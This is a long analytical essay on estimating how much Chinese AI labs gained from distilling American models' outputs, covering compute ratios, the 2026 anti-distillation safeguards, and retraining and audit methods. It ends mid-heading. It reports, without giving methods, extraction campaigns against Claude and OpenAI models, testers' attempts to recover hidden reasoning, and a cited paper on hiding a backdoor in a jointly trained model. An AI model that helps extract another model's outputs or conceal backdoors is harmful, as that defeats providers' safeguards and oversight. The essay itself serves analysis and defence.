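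Even comparing two labs' chthe total number of chips can overstate the follower's disadvantage in any one training run. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that export controls have less effect on individual training runs than on a whole industry. A lab with a sixteenth of its rival's chips might use most of them to train one model, while its rival splits its chips between training several models and serving millions of customers. The follower would still have fewer chips left for experiments, so its methods might improve more slowly.

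Outsiders don't know precisely how many chips Chinese firms have. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced illicitly, which gave China the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s. Even the highest estimates of smuggling at the time were typically only in the tens of thousands of chips. An analyst who tracked smuggling carefully but missed the TSMC chips could have badly underestimated the total.

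Suppose an analyst thinks a group of Chinese labs has the equivalent of a million H100s when it has two million. Correcting the count reduces the American compute advantage from 16-fold to eightfold, and the counterfactual lag from 12.3 months to 9.2. With an observed lag of seven months, the erased lead falls from 5.3 months to 2.2. More than half of the effect that the analyst credited to distillation would have come from the undercount.

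Some newer sources of compute are just as hard to count. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026. The cards are designed for games and design work and fall just under the export limits. A million of them provide far less useful training compute than a million of Nvidia's best chips.

Renting is the largest channel, mostly through data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, though Tencent also has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. A contract may cover a few weeks or several years, so the number of chips a Chinese firm can rent doesn't show how many hours it used them. Fist and colleagues report the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called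 such accusations entirely unfounded. If the White House is right, an estimate that leaves out rented chips would greatly understate K3's compute, and progress that came from those chips could be wrongly attributed to distillation.

The ratio can also change faster than anyone can update an estimate. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, leaving Asian data centres with unused capacity. This raises the American advantage immediately, but for some time Chinese labs will keep releasing models they trained before the change. Combining the new ratio with the observed lag of those models would make the erased lead look too large.

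### Starting from distillation's efficiency

The effect of distillation can also be estimated from the opposite direction, without the observed lag. Suppose distillation lets a lab reach the same capability with *k* times less compute. That saving is worth 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. Dividing it by the counterfactual lag gives the share of the expected lead that distillation erases:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\ln k}{\ln R}$$

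The growth factor *g* cancels out, so this share avoids the largest uncertainty in the months formula. With IFP's figures, *k* is 4 and *R* is 16, so the share is one half.

Epoch AI tentatively puts *k* at "several-fold". Models distilled from R1 showed an improvement of that size on science questions. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper bound because other parts of the training also helped. OpenAI's "mini" models may use several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that rely on knowledge.

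If *k* is between 3 and 6, distillation erases 40% to 65% of the lead that a 16-fold advantage would produce, or 48% to 78% of the lead from a tenfold advantage. For the same values of *k*, it erases 4.9 to 7.9 months at 15-fold annual growth and 3.0 to 4.9 months at 80-fold. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is within the first range and above the second.

These estimates of *k* are weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Using a sixth of the tokens or a third of the parameters doesn't translate directly into a saving in total compute. The estimates also come mostly from small student models, and a large follower model with its own reinforcement learning probably saves less.

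Distillation's efficiency may also depend on how much compute the follower has. Fist and colleagues argue that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it can learn. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, repeats Anthropic's point that distilling at scale takes substantial compute. If so, *k* falls as the American compute advantage, *R*, rises. Suppose *k* is 4 when *R* is 16 but only 3 when *R* is 50. The share of the lead that distillation erases would fall from 50% to 28%. Chip restrictions would then have reduced what followers gain from distillation as well as slowing their own research.

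### What the method can bound

The residual is the most that distillation could have contributed only if none of the follower's other differences from the frontier held it back. Analysts sometimes treat it as a maximum regardless, because it also contains innovation, benchmark tuning and uncounted compute. Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute probably also find better methods faster. If Chinese labs' methods are less efficient, distillation may have added more than the residual, because part of its contribution offset that weakness.

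The formula is more useful for testing whether someone's claims are consistent. Suppose a commentator says that distillation erased 6.5 months of the lead and that followers now trail by seven. Without distillation, they would trail by 13.5 months. At 15-fold growth a year, that lag requires a 21-fold compute advantage, which is not far above IFP's estimate. At 30-fold growth, it requires a 46-fold advantage, which is far more than IFP found and close to the American advantage in producing chips. Anyone who believes both that growth is 30-fold a year and that Chinese labs have a sixteenth of the compute should therefore estimate a smaller effect from distillation, unless Chinese methods are considerably worse.

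The same test applies to a lab that says distillation contributed nothing. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.9-fold gap in effective compute. If the gap in actual compute is 16-fold, the follower has made up the remaining factor of 3.3 some other way. It might have had more chips than outsiders counted, or borrowed other labs' methods and data more successfully than they borrowed its own. If its own research explains the whole factor, that research must have made its methods 3.3 times as efficient as the frontier labs' methods. Ablations could show such a gain over published methods, but not over the many methods that frontier labs keep secret.

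## What happens when access to the teacher is cut

A follower lab that loses access to frontier models has to train its next model with few or none of their outputs. If that model falls further behind than it would have with access, the extra gap is roughly the effect of distillation. A resemblance between the follower's model and a frontier model is weaker evidence, because two models may write alike for other reasons, and even clear signs that one learned from the other don't show how much it gained.

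The lag after a cut still doesn't exactly match the counterfactual lag, because the lab keeps the teacher outputs it has already collected but has had no time to develop substitutes for the teacher.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data that distillers took from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI also tightened its protections. ChinaTalk reports that testers' success rate at recovering the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models fell from 54% to less than 1%.

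Both companies measured their own results. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic relied on internal evaluations and doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller if it missed some campaigns.

Anthropic's percentages cover only reasoning text, but a distiller can also learn from other material. If the findings of OpenAI's cybersecurity study apply more widely, a lab that loses access to reasoning text can still learn a good deal from visible outputs.

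Anthropic also introduced the safeguards gradually, alongside recent versions of Claude, so no single date separates easy access from restricted access. A study that treated 12 October as the cut-off would count some already restricted months as unrestricted and probably underestimate the effect.

### The reported switch to GPT-6 Astra

On 28 October The Information, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies these as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, released on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the following week. According to IBTimes UK, the sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the labs towards OpenAI. Nobody has published account records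 or training data to support the claim, and none of the three companies had confirmed it.

The dates fit the claim. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 44 days before DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash 1017. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune an existing model, but not to train a large new one. The release came only five days after Anthropic announced its restrictions, so if the restrictions caused the switch, they must have been making distillation harder well before the announcement.

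OpenAI could itself use Rawat and colleagues' method to test part of the claim, because it has Astra's reasoning traces and Moonshot releases the weights of its main models. It could check whether K3.1 Pro assigns the traces a much higher probability than K3 does.

In late November, an unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. The person also said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If this is right, Moonshot considers frontier outputs worth some effort to obtain, which is evidence that they help. But a lab might make the same effort for a small gain if the alternatives took more work or money.

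### Delayed models and the nine-month figure

Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. It projected this from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trailed by three to six months in September, and assumed that distillation would become harder still. It gave no calculation for the nine-month figure.

The evidence about Zhipu's delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, is also mixed. Tom's Hardware linked Zhipu's delays to reduced access to chips. In the Reuters report in The Business Times, one source said that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay and that new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Those restrictions took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain much of the delay to a model that Zhipu had planned to release that month. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model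 behind GLM-5.4, and a project that large could run late even without outside interference.

More recent measurements don't show a clear increase in the lag. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days on one index. On the Artificial Analysis index, EconoTimes puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, while Tom's Hardware puts it 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, with scores of 47 and 65.

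K3.1 Pro's results are a poor test of the restrictions. Moonshot released the model less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the company may have trained it on text already collected from Claude, and possibly on Astra's outputs.

### Other changes at the same time

The chip rule is the largest complication. It requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres outside the United States. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. If K4 arrives late and weak, the chip rule could be the main reason.

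Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects limits on distillation to slow the post-training of interim models first, and limits on computing power to have a major impact on the pretraining of new flagships. A disappointing update to an existing model would therefore be better evidence about distillation than a late flagship.

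A change to the tests can also be mistaken for a change in a lab's progress. Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, which include one for how often a model makes things up. Comparing a July score with a November score would make that revision look like lost progress. Recalculating the earlier models' scores with the new method avoids this.

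A lab's lag also grows between releases, even if its research is going well. A lab that releases a model with a four-month lag and then releases nothing for six months will be up to ten months behind by the end of that period. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, about a month before Anthropic announced its results. Researchers should compare labs at the same point in their release cycles and account for any delay in the next release.

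The gap was already narrowing before the restrictions. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in benchmark scores at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by the autumn. If followers would otherwise have kept catching up, a steady gap after the restrictions could mean that losing access slowed them.

### Comparing dependent labs with other labs

A difference-in-differences design is a standard way to deal with such complications. Researchers compare labs that relied on frontier outputs with labs that didn't, before and after the cut. Any change that affects both groups equally, such as a faster American frontier, then cancels out. The figures below are invented.

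| | Lag before | Lag after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent labs | 7 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Comparison labs | 8 months | 9.5 months | 1.5 months |

$$\text{effect}=(10-7)-(9.5-8)=1.5\text{ months}$$

An analyst who looked only at the dependent labs would attribute all 3 months to the cut. Comparing the two groups only after the cut would suggest an effect of half a month, because it leaves out the dependent labs' earlier advantage.

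The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cut. If the dependent labs had already been catching up, and would have gained another month on the comparison labs over the period, the effect would be 2.5 months. If the groups had been moving in parallel, but the chip rule delayed the dependent labs by a month more than the others, the effect would be only half a month.

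Differences in how labs get their chips could help separate the effects of the two restrictions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Anthropic accuses all four of distillation. If Zhipu and DeepSeek fall as far behind as Moonshot and Alibaba, the chip rule is probably not the main cause.

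Researchers could also compare labs by how heavily they distilled, but they would need current figures. DeepSeek was a light user of Claude in Anthropic's February disclosure, but by July its daily rate was higher than Moonshot's.

The small number of labs may be the hardest problem to overcome. Suppose the change in an individual lab's lag typically varies by 2 months for unrelated reasons. With four dependent labs and two comparison labs, the standard error is

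$$2\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{2}}\approx1.7\text{ months}$$

An effect of 1.5 months would then be indistinguishable from chance, but an effect of 6 months would be easy to see. This design could therefore test the Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months, provided the cut was nearly complete.

### Results that would separate large and small dependence

| What researchers measure | Expected if dependence is large | Expected if dependence is small |
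|---|---|---|
| Lag of dependent labs relative to comparison labs | Grows by several months | Hardly changes |
| Skills that suffer | Mainly those for which the lab collected outputs | All skills about equally, or none |
| Labs with similar access to chips | Heavier distillers lose more | Past distillation makes little difference |
| Interim updates | Improve less than before the cut | Improve at the usual rate |

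Comparing skills within one lab is especially useful because it doesn't need a second lab. A chip shortage should slow progress in most skills, whereas losing Claude's coding sessions should mainly slow progress in coding. The test is imperfect because coding agents also need a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning.

The earliest useful results should come from models released between about mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027. This assumes that Anthropic's restrictions were fully working by mid-October and that a lab needs two to four months to collect data, train on it and release a model. Operators that already rent restricted computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get permission to continue, so many of these models may have avoided the chip rule's most severe effects. Flagship models released from mid-2027 will be much harder to interpret.

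An early estimate of the cutoff's effect could be too low or too high. A lab can keep using old Claude outputs for months, so the effect may grow as they become outdated. It may later shrink as the lab hires experts and builds its own training environments. Researchers would have to follow several generations of models to tell a temporary setback from a lasting one.

### When a lab finds another teacher

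The most serious limitation is that labs can replace one teacher with another. Suppose a lab is 7 months behind with Claude, 7.5 months behind with Astra, and 13 months behind with no frontier outputs. If Anthropic cuts off the lab's access and the lab switches to Astra, its lag grows by half a month. That increase measures the value of Claude over Astra, but frontier outputs as a whole reduce the lab's lag by 6 months.

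A small effect could therefore mean either that the lab never gained much from distillation or that it quickly found an equally good teacher. Switching can be fast, as Anthropic saw when MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within a day. A large effect would be more informative because it would have appeared despite any switching.

Cutting access would cleanly test how much a follower lab relies on distillation only if every frontier lab restricted access at about the same time and follower labs had no good open models to learn from. If Moonshot was using Google's and Meta's models, as Reuters' source says, neither condition held in late 2026. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives to distil, so follower labs will probably keep looking for other models to replace the ones they lose.

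### ByteDance as a comparison lab

A good comparison lab would compete in the same market and face the same chip restrictions, but not rely on frontier models' outputs. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the most obvious candidate. According to AI Under Heaven, it used to distill OpenAI's products but has banned its researchers from distilling closed-weight models since 2023. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, extended the ban to every model that ByteDance didn't build.

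Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* reports Zhang Yiming's explanation that the company should be willing to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals". World Journal's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾* adds that ByteDance checks API use to enforce its restrictions.

These accounts come from people inside a company that would like to avoid American sanctions. The Information reported that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House. However, Stan (2026) points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the original policy is several years older than the threat of sanctions. Anthropic's public accusations also cover most of ByteDance's main Chinese rivals but not ByteDance itself.

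ByteDance's results support both sides of the dispute. Stan writes that several smaller Chinese labs accused of distillation have overtaken the company, and its employees reportedly see the ban as one reason.

In March 2026, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 was the best Chinese model on Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between their answers. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 39 points, according to Stanford University figures relayed in CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said ByteDance might be only six months behind the frontier, according to Caixin Global's *Why ByteDance matters more than DeepSeek in the global AI race* (2026). A Chinese lab can apparently get quite close to the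 frontier without distilling closed models directly.

ByteDance's Seed2.0 was weaker at coding, the area where its rivals allegedly distilled most. ByteDance itself says the model trails Claude at generating code, according to The Decoder. On a widely used software engineering test, it reported 76.5% for Seed2.0 Pro and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the idea that distillation helps most with coding, but one lab's results can't rule out that different research priorities explain the gap.

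ByteDance also has far more money than its smaller rivals, which complicates any direct comparison. World Journal cites an estimate that ByteDance's AI models bring in $4 billion a year, more than those of all other Chinese model companies combined. If ByteDance can use three times as much computing power as Moonshot, and frontier effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the extra compute should put it about 4.9 months ahead (12 × ln(3)/ln(15)). If ByteDance were instead one month behind, the shortfall to explain would be 5.9 months, and distillation would be only one possible explanation.

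A constant advantage in computing power matters less in a difference-in-differences study, which compares changes in lag. The wider ban in July is a bigger problem, because until then ByteDance may have been learning from open Chinese models that had themselves learned from Claude. If losing those models set it back in the autumn, its lag would have grown for a reason unrelated to Anthropic's restrictions, and the study would underestimate what dependent labs lost. Researchers should therefore also use other comparison labs, if they can find any that clearly didn't distil.

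### Capabilities that followers could never query

Frontier labs sometimes withhold a model from the public. Followers can't query such a model, so the time they take to match it is another test of their dependence on the teacher. They probably don't need direct access if they match withheld models as quickly as public ones, but access probably matters if withheld models take them several months longer.

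ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American labs held all new models for an extra six months. If Chinese labs depend heavily on those releases, their own progress should slow by a similar amount. The size of the slowdown could be used to estimate dependence:

$$\text{pass-through}=\frac{\text{extra time followers take}}{\text{extra time labs hold models back}}$$

The time until release and the time until a follower matches the model both have to be counted from the date the American lab finished it. If labs hold models for three months longer and followers match them two months later than before, the pass-through, or the share of the added delay that reaches followers, is two-thirds. If followers lose no time, it is zero. The pass-through would reflect everything followers gain from a public release, including seeing which features customers want, so distillation alone would account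 for less.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available case. When Anthropic launched the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. 80,000 Hours later said that China was expected to have an equally good model "within months", which implies that it didn't have one yet. If a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview in early December, the lag would be eight months, compared with an average of about seven months across models. That difference is too small to draw a conclusion from one model. Anthropic may also have restricted access to Mythos Preview because it was an unusually large advance, and followers would take longer to match such a model even if they could query it.

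Cybersecurity is a promising area for this test because American providers block many requests for help with attacks, even on their public models. Yet GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is close to the overall average, so blocked requests don't seem to have held Zhipu back much. That lag means GLM-5.3, announced in August, was about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview. If Zhipu collected another American model's cybersecurity solutions, as Anthropic alleges, then its access to this capability wasn't completely cut off.

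Followers may also learn from a withheld model indirectly, if its developer distils it into a public one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public two months after launching Mythos Preview. A Chinese model that caught up after June could have learned from Fable 5, but the Chinese model's release date alone wouldn't show whether it had.

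## Training records, audits and re-runs

A follower lab's own records could show what text it trained on, which models wrote that text, and how the lab's model scored before and after training on it. Outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as account records or changes in how far the lab trails the leaders after its access to their models is cut. None of the accused Chinese labs appears to have shared its training records for a leading model, but Chinese researchers have published a good deal about smaller projects.

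### What published documents show

Reuters' November 2026 review of Chinese documents found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times reported that Chinese companies have written software to automate the work and use specialist staff to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuses it.

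The papers that Reuters describes concern models far smaller than the leading labs' flagships. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that used OpenAI's o1. The team first fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. That model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. o1-mini solved 21 and o1-preview solved 12, so the fine-tuned model's one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck.

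They then turned about 5,000 of the o1-derived answers into 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, and used them to train a general Qwen model of the same size. Its score rose from 77.2 to 87.2 on one test of general answers but fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a test of Chinese facts.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked on a still smaller scale in *AgentConductor*. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan, had OpenAI's GPT-4o plan how a group of AI agents should divide a programming problem. They collected 4,500 examples, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

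Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 39 times as many parameters as the larger of these students and over 900 times as many as the smaller. The teams' resources also differ. A university team with few chips starts from another company's finished model and may have no practical alternative to a teacher. Moonshot trains its own base models and can pay for other data, so the university's reliance on OpenAI is weak evidence about Moonshot's.

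In July 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of dozens of papers. Cheung found that many of the researchers worked for the Chinese military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In one project, researchers at Xidian University and a paramilitary police laboratory collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The papers describe experiments with frontier models from 2023 and 2024 because Chinese journals take a year or two to publish.

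Some of the review's evidence is shaky. Three of its footnotes cite papers on the wrong subjects, apparently because the citations were swapped. Cheung also presents one paper as an attempt to conceal a model's origin, but judging by its title and Cheung's own note, it is about hiding a backdoor in a model that several parties train together, which is unrelated to copying an American model. Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in the summary but describes its role as "not decisive" in the conclusion.

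Cheung also cites DeepSeek's paper on R1, but only for its finding that distillation can work better than other kinds of fine-tuning. Neither review reports that a leading lab has admitted training its flagship model on an American model's outputs. The lack of an admission is weak evidence of innocence, since a lab that had broken a provider's terms would be unlikely to publish the details.

### What complete records would contain

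Complete records would list every source of data at each stage of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For model-written text, they would also list the model that wrote it, the date, the prompt, and how many times the student model trained on it. They would include checkpoints, which are saved copies of the student's weights, from just before and just after the lab used each disputed dataset. They would also need a separate log of any grades from a teacher model.

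The share of training data that came from each teacher is easy to calculate from such a list, but it's a poor measure of how much that teacher improved the model. If a lab trained on 20 trillion tokens and 400 billion came from Claude, Claude's share would be 2% whether those tokens included most of the lab's difficult coding sessions or covered tasks the model already did well.

The records also have to document every rewrite of the training text. Before Huang and colleagues trained their mathematics model on o1's solutions, they trained it on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in more detail. A checkpoint saved between the two steps would contain nothing from o1, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini would already have influenced it. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished model would therefore show only what training on o1's solutions added, not the total contribution of OpenAI's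 models.

Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. If Qwen 3.5 also wrote some of the training data for Qwen 3.7, then removing Claude's own text from that data would not remove all of Claude's influence.

### Retraining without the disputed data

Suppose a model scores 50 just before it trains on a teacher's outputs and 60 just after. The 10-point rise reflects both the quality of the data and the additional training, since a model often improves with more training on almost any decent data. To separate the two effects, someone has to go back to the checkpoint that scored 50 and train it again on different data. The scores below are invented.

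| Further training from the same checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| More of the lab's existing data | 54 |
| The best substitute data the lab could get | 57 |
| The disputed outputs | 60 |

All three training runs use the same amount of compute. Extra training accounts for 4 points and better data for another 6, but the lab could have gained 3 of those 6 without the teacher. The teacher's outputs therefore account for 3 points, less than a third of the rise between the two checkpoints.

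The answer depends on what "the same compute" covers. The teacher generated its answers on the provider's chips, but the lab might have to use its own chips to generate the substitute data. If that left less compute for training, the model trained on the substitute data might score 55 instead of 57, and the teacher's contribution would be 5 points. Counting only training compute compares the quality of the two datasets, but counting the lab's whole compute budget gives a better estimate of how much distillation helped the lab.

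The lab should then put both models through the same reinforcement learning, with each model learning from its own attempts, because the difference between them could shrink or grow before release. It also needs to repeat the runs. If otherwise identical runs typically vary by 1 point, a single comparison has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 3-point effect is barely distinguishable from chance. Three runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

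The same experiment can test a lab's claims about its own inventions. The Business Times reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Zhipu could train four versions: one with both the new design and any frontier-model outputs it had used, one with each alone, and one with neither. Comparing their scores would show how much each contributed and whether their effects overlapped.

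### What a re-run would cost

The cost of a re-run depends mostly on how early the disputed data entered training, because everything after that point has to be repeated. Suppose a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, learned from 200 billion disputed tokens during fine-tuning. Training on a substitute dataset of the same size takes 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹), or about 4.4 × 10²² operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the re-run takes about 31,000 chip-hours and costs about $62,000.

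Repeating the reinforcement learning could cost far more. If this took as much compute as V3's pretraining, it would need about 2.3 million chip-hours, or $4.6 million. If the disputed text had entered during pretraining, the lab would have to repeat pretraining too. One full run at the upper guess for K3's training compute, 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost about $51 million. A lab short of chips would also have to delay other work.

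A smaller experiment could train several small models with and without the disputed data, but it is hard to predict the effect on the flagship from the results. Suppose the teacher adds 8 points to a 3-billion-parameter model and 5 points to a 30-billion-parameter one. If the gain kept falling by 3 points with every tenfold increase in size, the teacher would make a 3-trillion-parameter model 1 point worse, which is hard to believe if the lab chose to keep the data. Small experiments are more reliable for ranking datasets than for estimating how many months a flagship gained.

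### Estimating influence from checkpoints

A lab that has kept its checkpoints can estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on a piece of text. The influence of training example *z* on test question *q* is

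$$I(z,q)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\ell(w_k,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_k,q)$$

Here *w*ₖ is the *k*th checkpoint, *η*ₖ is the size of the training step at that point and ∇ℓ is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also reduces the loss on the question. For a model with two weights, suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for the example and (1, −1) for the question, and the step size is 0.1. The product is 0.1 × (2 − 1), so one step on the example should lower the loss on the question by about 0.1.

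Adding up the scores for every Claude-written example would suggest which skills Claude's outputs affected most. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that they had applied a related method, influence functions, to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

These estimates can't replace a re-run. If a lab's own examples and Claude's taught the same skill, both would get credit, although the model might have learned it from either set alone. The scores also don't cover data the lab didn't use, so they can't show how well a substitute would have worked. They may be most useful for choosing which datasets are worth the expense of retraining.

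### Olmo 3 as a calibration case

Olmo 3 would be a good model on which to test all these methods, because the Allen Institute for AI has published its training data, code and checkpoints, including the data that other models wrote. Researchers could remove one teacher's examples at a time, retrain from the published checkpoint and measure how much performance drops. They could then give other analysts only what outsiders know about a follower's model, such as its weights and estimated compute, and compare the analysts' estimates with the measured effect.

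One pass over the supervised fine-tuning set with the largest version (32 billion parameters) would take only about 2,700 H100-hours under the assumptions above. Making the data took much more compute. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that the project used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud computing, for its synthetic data. A fair re-run needs a good substitute for the removed examples, and making one could take far more compute than the training.

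A re-run could also measure how much distillation contributed to Olmo 3's token savings, for which Epoch AI gave only an upper limit. The result might not apply to a much larger model such as K3.

### Checking that the records are genuine

An accused lab could delete incriminating files before showing anyone its records. One safeguard is for the lab to publish a hash of its data and checkpoints during training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different code. The lab could then keep the files secret for years but could not alter them unnoticed.

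*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a lab to prove that particular data produced its model. The lab gives a verifier its data, code and checkpoints. It also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so it can't choose convenient ones later. The verifier repeats some stretches of the training and checks that each one ends close to the lab's next checkpoint. Another check needs less compute and relies on models temporarily fitting text unusually well just after training on it. If the lab used a text in one stretch, the next checkpoint should usually assign it a higher probability than the previous checkpoint did.

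Repeating all of the training would take as much computing as the original run, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose a lab divides its training into 100 stretches and secretly uses Claude's text in five. A verifier who repeats 10 stretches at random has a 42% chance of catching at least one of the five, and needs to repeat 45 to reach 95%. The verifier might find the hidden text sooner by starting with stretches that were followed by a jump in the model's scores.

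Even if auditors re-run the right stretch of training, they could miss a small amount of hidden text, because chips round numbers slightly differently and repeated training rarely gives identical weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences across three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, so the method would have to work at a vastly larger scale to check a flagship model.

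A proof of this kind also can't show who wrote the text. A lab could hand over its real training data but label Claude's answers in it as its own staff's work. An auditor who had both the lab's training data and Anthropic's stored replies could search for matches. Matches would be much stronger evidence that the lab trained on Claude's answers than anything either company could produce alone, although an exact search would miss answers that had been reworded.

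### Lawsuits, audits and testimony

A court could force both sides to produce records through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each party must give the other relevant documents. In copyright cases against OpenAI, the authors' lawyers agreed on terms for inspecting its training data on a secured computer with no internet access. A similar arrangement could let experts examine a follower's checkpoints without making them public.

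Lawyers quoted in Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* think American companies could sue Chinese rivals for breaking their terms of service and claim damages for lost sales. But they expect conclusive evidence to be hard to gather, especially if the distillers worked through middlemen abroad, and they see little benefit in years of litigation when models change so quickly. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval.

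Trade secret law is another possible route. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, compares distillation with an earlier case about a bot that copied more insurance quotes than a person could have collected by hand. The firm thinks a court might treat unauthorised distillation as misappropriation for similar reasons. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law describes a suit filed in February 2025 that claimed extracting data from a generative AI system was trade secret theft. A ruling on that question would settle whether the conduct was lawful, but would not necessarily show how much it improved anyone's model.

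By late November 2026, no American provider appears to have sued a Chinese lab over distillation, and no independent auditor appears to have published an examination of an accused lab's training records. The clearest courtroom evidence of distillation concerns an American company, xAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted this while testifying in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, but only to "some extent". His testimony is good evidence that xAI distilled the models, but it includes no quantities and no estimate of what Grok gained.

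People familiar with the Chinese labs' work, such as Reuters' sources on the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot, have spoken only anonymously. An engineer who brought data lists and test scores from successive checkpoints would give much better evidence, because others could check the files.

### Why both sides keep their records secret

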